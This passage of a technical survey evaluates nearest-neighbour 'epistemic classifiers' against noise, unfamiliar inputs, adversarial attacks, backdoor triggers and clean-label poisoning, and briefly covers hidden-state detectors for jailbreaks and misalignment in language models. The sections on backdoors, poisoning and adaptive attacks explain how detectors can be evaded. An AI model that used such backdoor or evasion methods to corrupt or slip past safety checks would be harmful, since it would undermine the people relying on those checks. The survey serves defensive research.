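| Synthetic Control | pattern in a simulated time series | 60 | 6 | 99.0% |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 96.0% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, in eight groups | 3,072 | 8 | 97.4% |

These networks had modest accuracy, even for their time. The MNIST network misclassified 4% of the digits, while the convolutional network that Papernot and McDaniel used two years earlier misclassified 0.8%.

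Virani and colleagues compared the epsilon-ball and k-NN methods with a softmax threshold. They adjusted k and the softmax cut-off to bring coverage close to that of the epsilon-ball. Coverage still differed: on clean traffic signs, the threshold accepts 46.6% of the test images, the epsilon-ball 48.8% and k-NN 59.5%.

### Clean data

On clean MNIST digits, the epsilon-ball accepts 59.0% of the predictions, and 99.7% of those are correct. The softmax threshold accepts 62.2%, of which 99.8% are correct. Per 10,000 digits, the rounded percentages give approximately these numbers:

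| Method | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Rejected | Correct among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 6,220 | 12 | 3,780 | 3,400 |
| k-NN | 6,710 | 7 | 3,290 | 2,900 |
| Epsilon-ball | 5,900 | 18 | 4,100 | 3,720 |
| Hybrid H-2 | 4,950 | 5 | 5,050 | 4,660 |

The threshold accepts more digits than the ball and makes fewer errors on them, although the difference of six errors could easily be due to chance. About 90% of the predictions that each method rejects are correct. A person who checked all 4,100 digits rejected by the ball would find about 380 errors, which is 95% of the network's mistakes.

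k-NN does better than the threshold here, and on the traffic signs it accepts 13 points more with no measurable loss of accuracy. But a lower softmax cut-off might have accepted just as many signs safely. A comparison at a single cut-off can't settle this, whereas a full curve of accuracy against coverage could.

Harikumar and Rana report such curves for CIFAR-10. One of their comparison methods considers how densely the training data surround an input in a hidden layer. The 60% of predictions it scored as most trustworthy were 99.3% accurate. LogitNorm, which retrains the network to keep its class scores from growing too large, reached 99.4% at the same coverage. At 80% coverage, LogitNorm reached 98.5% and the density-based method 96.6%. But LogitNorm's network was also more accurate overall, so the curves don't isolate the effect of the score used to rank predictions.

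### Noise

Virani and colleagues then added random noise to the test inputs. With moderate uniform noise, the results for the power grid and the digits were as follows:

| Method | Grid: accepted | Accuracy | MNIST: accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 77.0% | 72.1% | 30.6% | 88.8% |
| k-NN | 75.4% | 74.8% | 23.4% | 97.6% |
| Epsilon-ball | 33.1% | 73.8% | 10.8% | 90.1% |
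| Hybrid H-2 | 30.1% | 75.7% | 7.1% | 98.2% |

On the Grid data, the ball accepts less than half as many predictions as the threshold. It lets fewer errors through mainly because it accepts fewer predictions overall. More than a quarter of the predictions it accepts are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of its IK predictions on clean Grid data, so a user who had learned to trust IK on clean data would be badly misled.

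On MNIST, k-NN performs better than the ball. Per 10,000 noisy digits, k-NN accepts 2,340 and gets about 56 wrong, while the ball accepts 1,080 and gets about 107 wrong. A likely reason is that noise moves digits into sparse regions, where a ball may contain only one or two training examples. Agreement among so few examples is weak evidence, and k-NN always uses more. H-2 requires agreement from both neighbourhoods and makes about 13 errors, but it accepts 710 digits.

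Large noise reverses the ranking. For three of the data sets, Virani and colleagues shifted every measurement by a random amount of up to half its full range. (For the other three they used deliberate attacks instead.) The share of accepted predictions changed as follows:

| Method | Grid: clean | Large noise | Italy: clean | Large noise | Iris: clean | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
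| Softmax threshold | 66.1% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 79.6% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| k-NN | 69.2% | 77.6% | 90.9% | 71.8% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Epsilon-ball | 61.5% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 17.8% |

On the Grid data, the softmax threshold accepts more noisy inputs than clean ones, much as one would expect from Hein and colleagues' theorem. Only 43% of the accepted predictions on noisy inputs match the original labels, though those labels may no longer apply after so much noise.

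k-NN fails for the reason that the remote point (20, 0) illustrated earlier: a distance limit detects that an input lies outside the training data, and a fixed count of neighbours does not.

The ball still accepts 17.8% of the noisy irises, which is consistent with eight flowers out of 45. When there are only four measurements, random shifts sometimes put a flower close to a different real flower, which hardly ever happens with 13 or 24 measurements.

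Noise that shifts every measurement is also about the easiest change to detect with a distance limit. The benchmark doesn't include cases like a single failed sensor in an industrial plant, which might change only one of 24 measurements and might leave the activation within the radius.

### Overlapping classes

The evidence on ambiguous inputs comes from the simulation mentioned earlier, in which Virani and colleagues spread two clusters of points until they overlapped. Increasing the clusters' standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the best epsilon-ball coverage from about 1.00 to 0.44.

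They wanted coverage to fall, because no method should issue an IK where the classes mix. But the fall doesn't prove that the right inputs lost their IK. Tripling the standard deviation spreads the points over nine times the area, so if the number of points stays the same, more balls are also empty or nearly empty. Some of the lost coverage may therefore be due to sparse data rather than mixed classes.

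The main reason to have three verdicts is to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The published tables don't show how often the verdicts do this on any of the six real data sets, because the results combine IMK and IDK into one rejected group.

### Credibility on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested Deep k-Nearest Neighbours on images that their networks had no basis for classifying, and on rotated versions of familiar ones:

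| Training images | Test images | Mean credibility | Mean top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | letters A to J (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | house numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is much lower than the top softmax probability in every row, but the two scores have different scales. Credibility is a rank, so it averages about 50% or more on ordinary inputs, where the top softmax probability is usually above 80%. Both scores therefore drop a long way on unfamiliar images, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which one separates the two groups better.

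If the letters' mean credibility is 6%, a cut-off of 30% would reject at least four in five of them, but it could also reject nearly a third of ordinary digits.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Later studies directly measure how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. A second measure, called the miss rate here, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the cut-off is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass.

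Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the labels and used only distance. They rescale each activation from the network's next-to-last layer to length 1 and find the k-th nearest training example, z₍ₖ₎. The score is its l2 distance from the input:

$$r_k(x) = \left\lVert \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2} - \frac{h(z_{(k)})}{\lVert h(z_{(k)})\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 .$$

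An input passes if this distance is at most ε, or equivalently, if the ε-ball around it contains at least k examples. The GE rule has no such minimum.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and k = 50, the miss rate averaged 29% over five collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 58% for a softmax threshold. The results on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes, were more mixed:

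| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate: softmax | Miss rate: k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 68.0% | 10.9% |
| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| Scenes (Places) | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Average | 67.0% | 54.7% |

The better average comes entirely from the textures. Without them, k-NN distance misses 69% and the softmax threshold 67%.

Changing the training method made a larger difference. Sun and colleagues also trained a network with a contrastive method, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and the average miss rate of k-NN distance fell to 38%. Searching only 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, raised the miss rate by less than a percentage point, so k-NN distance needs far less storage than the full training set would take.

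Without rescaling the activations, the contrastive network's miss rate was about 99%. Familiar images tend to produce longer activations than unfamiliar ones, which distorts plain l2 distance. For example, two familiar activations that point the same way but have lengths 20 and 30 are 10 apart, while an unfamiliar one of length 5 is only 9.4 from a familiar one of length 8 at right angles to it. After rescaling every activation to length 1, these distances become 0 and 1.41.

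But rescaling also removes the information about length that protected the GE ball against large noise. In the six-point example, the remote input (20, 0) points in the same direction as (3, 0) and (4, 0), so its rescaled distance from both is zero. A system that has to detect both broken sensors and unfamiliar photographs might need to check length and direction separately.

Sun and colleagues also derive their rule as an estimate of the best possible detector, assuming that unfamiliar activations are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. Feature collapse violates this assumption because it puts the activations of unfamiliar inputs inside those regions.

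### Results from larger benchmarks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 detection methods under common rules. They separated "near" unfamiliar images, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, from "far" images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, for example, near images show other kinds of object, and far images show digits, textures or scenes. The AUROC values were:

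| Familiar data | Near: softmax | Near: k-NN distance | Far: softmax | Far: k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 81.6% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 71.1% | 85.2% | 90.2% |

In the CIFAR-10 tests, k-NN distance detected near images, meaning unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class, better than every other method that doesn't retrain the network. In the full ImageNet tests, it did worse on near images than the plain softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every test. Near images are the more worrying kind for an epistemic classifier, because a person is least likely to notice them.

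Papers from 2026 still use k-NN distance as a standard comparison, though they sometimes overstate its performance. *COMBOOD* (2026), which reports beating it in most tests, calls it the best such method in OpenOOD's evaluation for both near and far images, but that isn't true of the ImageNet results above. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 89.5% for k-NN distance and 86.2% for softmax. These figures are identical to Zhang and colleagues' results for far images, so they add no new evidence.

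Other recent work suggests that distance helps under narrower conditions. In the benmarks of *CORE* (2026), the results of methods that use activations varied more between convolutional networks and transformers than those of any other type of method. *CORE* also points to hubness, which can make unfamiliar inputs look close to a familiar cluster. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) warns that distance-based and softmax-based detectors both get worse when all the training data come from one domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection, which are close to the uses the GE group had in mind. A plausible cause is that training only on scans doesn't require a network to preserve the features that distinguish scans from other inputs.

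The most discouraging results come from *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), which tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. Each test separated one group of materials, such as oxides or cubic crystals, from the rest, and the relative size of the two sets determined which counted as familiar. Across 264 combinations of property, network design and group, k-NN distance had a mean AUROC of 51%. The best detector, which measured the angle to the nearest training example, reached 53%.

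Yu and colleagues tested whether the activations contained the information needed to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones by training simple classifiers on labelled examples of both. Even with these labels, the mean AUROC was only 54%, so in most settings a better distance measure for the same layer would not have solved the problem. In a minority of settings, the classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly.

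These networks predict numbers, so their training doesn't group examples into classes, and the results may be worse than they would be for a classifier. The definition of "unfamiliar" is also questionable. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network was no less accurate on the materials labelled unfamiliar, and letting such materials pass is arguably not an error. Where accuracy did drop, distance-based detectors worked better when the drop was larger. Even so, when Yu and colleagues used the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold, the best one closed only 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding the worst predictions first.

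Checking the raw input, which the GE benchmark did not do, might recover information that later layers lose. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, compare each input feature with statistics of the training data and then pass the resulting trust values through the network. They used neighbour distance as a baseline on small image collections. The input comparison accounted for most of their system's ability to detect unfamiliar and corrupted images, but only on data sets that suited it.

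### Cut-offs, kinds of change and repeated runs

The miss rate is measured with the check set so that 5% of familiar inputs fail it. Whether this is acceptable depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier like Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. With a miss rate of 29%, the detector flags 71 of the unfamiliar images and about 5,000 familiar ones. Only about one warning in 71 is for an unfamiliar image, and people may soon stop reading the warnings. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar input at a time.

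Cut-offs and other settings must also be tuned on data. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for choosing settings on the test images themselves. Their own benchmark uses separate unfamiliar images for tuning, but these come from the same sources as some of the test images. For CIFAR-10, they tune on 20 categories of the Tiny ImageNet collection and use other categories from it as near test images. Someone who installs a classifier in a factory has no such examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Virani and colleagues tuned on ordinary validation data only, which is more realistic. But they matched the methods' coverage on clean data, so under noise they compare accuracies at very different levels of coverage.

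Researchers disagree about which changes a detector should react to. Papernot and McDaniel counted low credibility on rotated digits as a success, since ordinary networks classify such digits poorly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector should accept it as familiar. When they included blurred and restyled images among the familiar inputs, all the methods they examined had serious difficulty. A support set could be useful under either definition, but it would need a different radius for each.

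The GE results have no error bars or repeated training runs, and some of the test sets are tiny. The Iris network makes no errors on clean data, so that data set can't show whether rejection catches errors. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their smaller networks three times. On near images from CIFAR-10, the AUROC of k-NN distance had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so its lead over softmax there is probably real. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input with the average of each class, varied by 2.4 points, enough to change its place in the ranking.

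### Language models

Label agreement has no direct counterpart when a language model writes free text, because there is no short list of classes. Tests on hidden states therefore often use distance alone, and Mahalanobis distance is a common choice. For an activation h it is

$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)},$$

where μ is the average of the familiar activations and Σ describes how they vary. If they typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, independent direction, a step of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and as 5 in the second.

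*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences against prompts that circumvent a model's safety training, describes several such detectors. In MAAD, a benchmark for spotting misaligned behaviour in language models, Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. PALE uses a version of this distance to detect hallucinations. A third detector, for models that also process images, compares an input's distance from harmless examples with its distance from malicious ones. This is similar to the trust score, with harmless and malicious as the two classes.

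Ranking first among the baselines does not show how many failures Mahalanobis distance catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The ranking is also surprising, because on near images from the full ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 55%, against 71% for k-NN distance and 76% for softmax. Results on image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to which measure will work on a language model.

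Schmaltz's experiments, described in the previous section, combined individual neighbours with their labels, but only where a model's output could be sorted into a few classes. Mahalanobis distance needs no stored examples once μ and Σ are known, so it takes much less computation than a neighbour search. But this also means that a person who receives a warning has no similar past case to inspect.

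## Attacks aimed at the network, its neighbours and its data

Random noise seldom turns one class into another because it has no preferred direction, but an attacker can choose the direction. The network's derivatives show, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong class. Shifting every pixel a little in the direction that raises that score produces an adversarial example, which the network misclassifies although a person may notice no difference. Researchers usually limit the change with an lp norm. An l-infinity limit of 0.2 lets each pixel change by up to a fifth of the range from black to white.

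### Attacks that ignore the neighbours

Virani and colleagues attacked three of their six benchmark networks with a method that takes many small steps of this kind. They aimed it only at the base classifier, without accounting for the support sets. The figures below imply that accuracy fell to about 2% on digits, 8% on traffic signs and 57% on the simulated time series (Synthetic Control).

| Method | MNIST: accepted | Accuracy | Traffic signs: accepted | Accuracy | Time series: accepted | Accuracy |
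|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 85.1% | 2.6% | 63.1% | 6.4% | 24.3% | 56.2% |
| k-NN | 22.2% | 2.8% | 41.4% | 9.9% | 44.0% | 95.5% |
| Epsilon-ball | 0.0% | – | 14.0% | 1.5% | 34.3% | 94.2% |
| Hybrid H-2 | 0.0% | – | 10.2% | 1.8% | 30.7% | 95.7% |

The softmax threshold accepts more attacked digits than clean ones because the attack raises the score that the threshold measures. The epsilon-ball accepts none of the attacked digits, probably because the attack used its whole allowance and pushed the activations past the region where the training examples lie. The ball also accepts none when its support comes from the class scores alone, which fits this explanation. A weaker attack that moved the activations only as far as the training examples of the wrong class would not leave the ball empty, so the 0% acceptance rate is partly due to the attack's strength.

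On the traffic signs, the ball accepts 140 of every 1,000 attacked images, and the network classifies only two of those 140 correctly. Its IK predictions on clean signs were 99.9% accurate.

The time series are the only data on which the network still got many attacked inputs right, so they can be used to test whether a method identifies correct predictions under attack. The threshold failed this test because the predictions it accepted were no more accurate than the rest. k-NN accepted nearly three quarters of the correct predictions and few wrong ones.

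Virani and colleagues also repeated the tests with support from the layer of class scores alone. On the time series, the accuracy of k-NN's accepted predictions was 74.5%, compared with 95.5% for two layers. With one layer, k-NN accepted about 130 wrong predictions per 1,000 attacked series instead of 20, while its coverage on clean data was only five points higher. This is good evidence for using a second layer, although the attack was mild.

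The traffic sign results support it less clearly. With a second layer, the ball accepted 14.0% of attacked signs instead of 18.6%, a fall of a quarter, but it also accepted a third fewer clean signs. The second layer therefore mostly made the rule stricter for all signs.

Papernot and McDaniel had already found that neighbours can sometimes recover the right class. Against an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, accuracy on digits was 0.7% for the network and 94.4% for Deep k-Nearest Neighbours. Against the multi-step method that the GE group later used, Deep k-Nearest Neighbours reached only 16.8%. After a minimal change, most neighbours in the early layers still have the original label and can outvote those in the late layers. After a stronger attack, fewer neighbours have the original label. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that stronger attacks are also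 harder to detect.

### A compressed code and a second check

Bhushan and colleagues' version of the epistemic classifier looks for neighbours in the short codes produced by a variational autoencoder. The encoder gives each image a small range of codes, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from a random code in that range. Nearby codes therefore have to represent similar-looking images. Training the classifier jointly with the autoencoder also encourages images of the same class to have similar codes.

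This allows two checks. Suppose an attack moves the code of a handwritten 7 among the codes of 1s. The neighbours' labels then all match the wrong prediction, but the decoder reconstructs something like a 1, which does not match the 7 in the input. This mismatch lowers the verdict from IK to IMK.

On a set of MNIST digits, half of them attacked, the method accepted 53% of the predictions, and 99% of those were correct. A softmax threshold accepted 73%, of which 68% were correct. Per 10,000 digits, the method accepted about 50 errors and the softmax threshold more than 2,300. Because only half the digits were clean, at least 3% of the set must have been attacked and still accepted by the method. This exceeds its share of accepted errors, so some attacked digits evidently kept their correct prediction.

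The method still accepted 17.9% of attacked images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small photographs of clothing, and almost all of those predictions were wrong. This is probably because shirts, coats and pullovers look alike at this size. The decoder can rebuild a shirt as a coat and still match the input well, so the second check adds little when classes are similar. An attacker could also target the reconstruction directly, because the decoder is differentiable, like the classifier.

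### Attacks that aim at the neighbours

Neighbour methods are awkward to attack because a training example is either in the neighbourhood or outside it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the k nearest examples the same, so derivatives of the verdict don't show an attacker how to change the input. This can make a method look robust when the attack is unsuitable. An attacker who knows the training data can instead use the distances to the training examples, which change smoothly.

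Papernot and McDaniel tried such an attack on their own method. For each test image, they chose a training image from another class with a similar first-layer activation, then altered the test image to make the two activations more similar. They assumed an insider who has the training set, so that the defence would not depend on secrecy. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of digits, with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers, with a limit of 0.1.

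Papernot and McDaniel argued that even these successes were partly legitimate, because the altered images looked ambiguous or actually showed the wrong digit. They reasoned that an attacker has to match the first layer, which responds to simple shapes, and can only do so by changing what the picture shows. They concluded that an lp limit is a poor definition of a harmless change, since an image within the limit may no longer belong to its original class.

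Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replied with a stronger attack on digits. It used a smooth approximation of neighbourhood membership to move the input towards many examples of a wrong class in all layers at once, rather than imitating one training image in one layer. With a limit of 0.2, the new attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while their version of Papernot and McDaniel's attack reduced it to 88.9%. With a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

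The reply also weakens the argument about meaning. In Sitawarin and Wagner's example, most first-layer neighbours of the attacked image still have the correct label. The attacker did not need to match that layer because the later ones supplied enough votes. Whether the image's meaning changed depended on the norm. Attacks limited by l2 often altered a distinguishing detail, such as the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5, while those limited by l-infinity usually spread faint changes over the whole image, so that a person would still read the same digit.

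Attacks lowered the credibility of digits, but rejecting everything with credibility below 0.1 cut accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%. It also missed 28% of the attacked digits at a perturbation limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner still judged credibility a more robust warning than a softmax score.

Their next paper measured how far an image must move before the classifier fails. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, fooled every neighbour-based defence they tested on all 100 digits. They compared these defences with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images:

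| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | Average l2 change that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 |
| Neighbours in one late layer, ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.52 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.75 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.46 |
| Neighbours among raw pixels | 96.7% | 2.19 |

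Using neighbours made the ordinary network somewhat harder to fool, but no combination did as well as adversarial training alone. The attack is a heuristic, so it may miss smaller changes that would also succeed. For the single nearest neighbour among raw pixels, where the smallest successful change can be calculated exactly, that minimum averaged 2.48, while the changes found by the heuristic averaged 2.75.

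Fooling the classifier is easier than obtaining an IK, which requires every neighbour to agree with the wrong prediction. In the 2020 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner also tested a close equivalent of an IK by searching for digits with the maximum credibility, for which all 75 neighbours in each of four layers had the wrong label. The average change rose from 1.75 to 4.03. Changes of this size were clearly visible, and the altered digits had taken on features of the wrong class. Papernot and McDaniel's claim therefore holds up better for unanimous support than for the prediction, at least on MNIST. Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might overturn this result.

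The protection seems to come largely from the early layers. In the 2019 paper, nearly all the last-layer neighbours of attacked digits had the wrong label, whichever attack was used. An epistemic classifier that uses only late layers, as in the GE benchmark, would therefore lose much of this protection. The GE group's advice to include a layer near the input is sound, but nobody has tested it on their classifier against an attacker who knows about the support sets.

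Detectors are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. *GraphRectify* (2026) restates that these attacks can often bypass detectors that seemed reliable. It adds that a detector built on a network's hidden layers is tied to that network, and proposes a way to transfer such detectors between networks.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by making a large, visible change to a photograph while keeping the network's original prediction. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network kept its label every time with a softmax probability of about 1, but a second network recognised only 49% of the altered images. A pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the network.

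A softmax threshold flagged none of these images. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in a hidden layer flagged all of them, with its cut-off set for 5% false alarms on clean images. But once Borji included the detector in the attack's objective, the images evaded it and kept their labels as often as before. A distance limit could fail in the same way. The prediction still matches the original label, so accuracy among IK verdicts would not show that the picture had turned into coloured noise.

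### Backdoors in the network

Backdoor attacks corrupt the network during training. In the simplest version, an attacker adds a small mark, called the trigger, to some training images and relabels them as one target class. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but assigns the target class to any image with the trigger.

Yang, Virani and Iyer (2020), in *Countermeasure against backdoor attacks using epistemic classifiers*, proposed using the verdicts to detect such images. They reported that the method was effective on several public data sets and suggested that a detection should lead to a default action or a human decision.

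The system's verdict on a backdoored input should depend heavily on which examples it stores. Suppose a marked stop sign makes the network predict "speed limit". If all the stored examples are clean, the sign may lie among stop signs in an early layer and among speed-limit signs in a late one, which gives IMK. If the stored examples include the attacker's, the nearest ones are probably other marked stop signs, all labelled "speed limit". Their labels match the prediction in every layer, so the verdict is IK. Corrupting 1% of the GE traffic-sign data would supply about 350 such examples, far more than a k-NN search with k = 50 retrieves.

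A separately collected clean set avoids this problem, but distance alone may still miss the trigger. In 2023, Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, gave the defender 1,000 clean examples and no access to the training data. They compared a detector based on plain l2 distance with a version of Mahalanobis distance that they had adjusted for small samples. The AUROC values for four of their ten image attacks were:

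| Trigger | CIFAR-10: l2 | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | Traffic signs: l2 | Traffic signs: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Patches designed to evade detectors | 85% | 98% | 56% | 87% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 67% | 97% | 22% | 99% |
| Slight warping of the image | 41% | 93% | 31% | 99% |

An AUROC far below 50% means the detector tends to rate triggered images as more normal than clean ones. One explanation is that the trigger moves the activation into the dense middle of the target class. The examples in a support set from that layer would then all come from the target class and support the wrong prediction.

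Xian and colleagues also guarantee a limit on false alarms. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and n the number of clean examples, they choose the cut-off λ so that the share of clean examples scoring no higher than λ is

$$\hat F(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. With n = 1,000 and both α and δ at 5%, the square root is 0.043, so 99.3% of the clean examples must pass. Future clean inputs then trigger alarms at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence, provided they come from the same distribution. No comparable guarantee covers the share of triggered inputs detected, because that would require assumptions about a trigger the defender has never seen.

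Comparing layers can also help detect triggered images. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier detector, TED, which sorts stored examples by their distance from the input in each layer and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A rank of 1 means that the closest example has the predicted label, and a rank of 40 means that k-NN support would lack that label for any k below 40. Ordinary images tend to have low ranks in every layer, whereas a triggered image may lie among examples of its original class in early layers and reach the target class only in later ones.

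Attackers can obscure this pattern by leaving the correct labels on some triggered training images, or by training with a weaker trigger than the one they use later. The network then learns a less conspicuous association. Mo and colleagues found that combinations of these methods defeat the original detector. Their revised detector compares an input with examples of its predicted class and gives more weight to the most informative layers. They report a precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against all the adaptive attacks they tried. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with the share of triggered inputs detected. At those minimum values, about a fifth of triggered inputs would go undetected. Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where triggered inputs are much rarer than in a test.

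### Poisoned examples as support

In clean-label poisoning, an attacker tries to make a network misclassify an image chosen in advance, without mislabelling any training data or altering that image. For example, if the target is a particular photograph of an aeroplane, the attacker slightly changes some photographs of frogs so that their activations surround the aeroplane's. The changed photographs still look like frogs and are correctly labelled, but a network trained on them tends to extend its "frog" region to include the aeroplane.

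This is about the worst case for a support set. The training examples nearest to the aeroplane are the altered frogs, so they can justify the error they caused. Someone auditing the labels would find nothing wrong. The verdict depends on how many frogs the attacker planted. With five frogs and k = 10, some real aeroplanes would probably remain among the neighbours, and the verdict would be IMK. Fifty frogs could fill the neighbourhood and produce an IK.

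The same geometry can reveal the altered frogs before training. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found the k nearest neighbours of every training example in the network's next-to-last layer. They discarded an example if its label was not the most common one among its neighbours. An altered frog lies among aeroplanes, so if k is large enough, most of its neighbours are labelled as aeroplanes and it is discarded. They recommend a k of more than twice the number of planted images, because these then cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood.

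With k = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 planted images and only 0.6% of the clean ones, and after that all the attacks failed. A simpler filter, which discards the examples farthest from the centre of their class, removed 395 of the 800. In a harder test with only 500 images for the final stage of training, the neighbour filter removed nearly all the planted images but also 4.3% of the clean ones.

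Peri and colleagues tested the filter under favourable conditions. They first trained the network on clean data, then used its activations to inspect the additional images. Someone who collects a single large data set from the internet may have no clean subset to train on first, so the planted images could influence the activations used to find them. The attacks also predated the filter, so their designers had not tried to evade it.

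Filtering also causes a problem for the three verdicts. Where two classes really overlap, the filter tends to discard correct examples of the less common class. Those examples would have turned an IK into an IMK, so a support set built from the filtered data would show more agreement than one built from the original data. One remedy is to train on the filtered set but keep the discarded examples in the store, marked as suspect, so that a person can inspect them when they appear as neighbours.

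Keeping them leaves the system open to an easier kind of sabotage. A single planted example with a conflicting label can turn every nearby IK into an IMK, even if the network's predictions stay the same. An attacker who only wants to stop an automatic system from acting, or to overload the people who review its doubtful cases, would need to plant very few such examples.

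## Whether the neighbours explain the prediction

Similar training examples may share the predicted label without having caused the prediction. To find out whether they caused it, researchers have to remove them from the training data and see whether the prediction changes.

In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured how well the neighbours agree with the network's prediction and then tested whether they cause it, using MNIST and CIFAR-10.

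### Agreement layer by layer

For 1,000 test images from each collection, Yadav and Chaudhuri found the nearest training example at several layers, measuring distance by the angle between activations. They then checked how often its label matched the network's prediction:

| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 96.2% | 32.8% |
| End of the convolutional part | 98.3% | 75.6% |
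| Last layer | 99.8% | 88.1% |

The high first-layer agreement on MNIST depends little on what the network has learned. Handwritten digits with similar pixels are usually the same digit, so a search among raw pixels would do about as well. On CIFAR-10, agreement depends much more on what the network has learned. By the last layer, agreement is partly automatic because that layer's output determines the prediction. Even so, the nearest example has a different label for about one in eight CIFAR-10 images.

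Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that when agreement is close to 100%, the nearest-neighbour rule approximates the network everywhere, but their samples support this only for ordinary test images.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

For the causal test, Yadav and Chaudhuri took 500 test images from each collection. For each image, they removed the k training examples nearest to it in the last layer and trained a new network from scratch. They then compared the new network's prediction and loss with the original's. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

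| Examples removed | MNIST: predictions changed | CIFAR-10: predictions changed | CIFAR-10: loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | 68.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | 69.7% |

Two results weaken the case that the neighbours cause the CIFAR-10 predictions, even though one prediction in five changed when the network was retrained without them. If the neighbours were responsible, removing twenty should change more predictions than removing one, but it didn't. With 500 images, chance alone can move each percentage by three or four points, so all five CIFAR-10 percentages are compatible with a single constant rate. Removing supporting examples should also make the network less sure of the correct class and so raise the loss, but the loss fell for about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. Perhaps the original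 network, which served as the comparison for every image, happened to be worse than the retrained ones.

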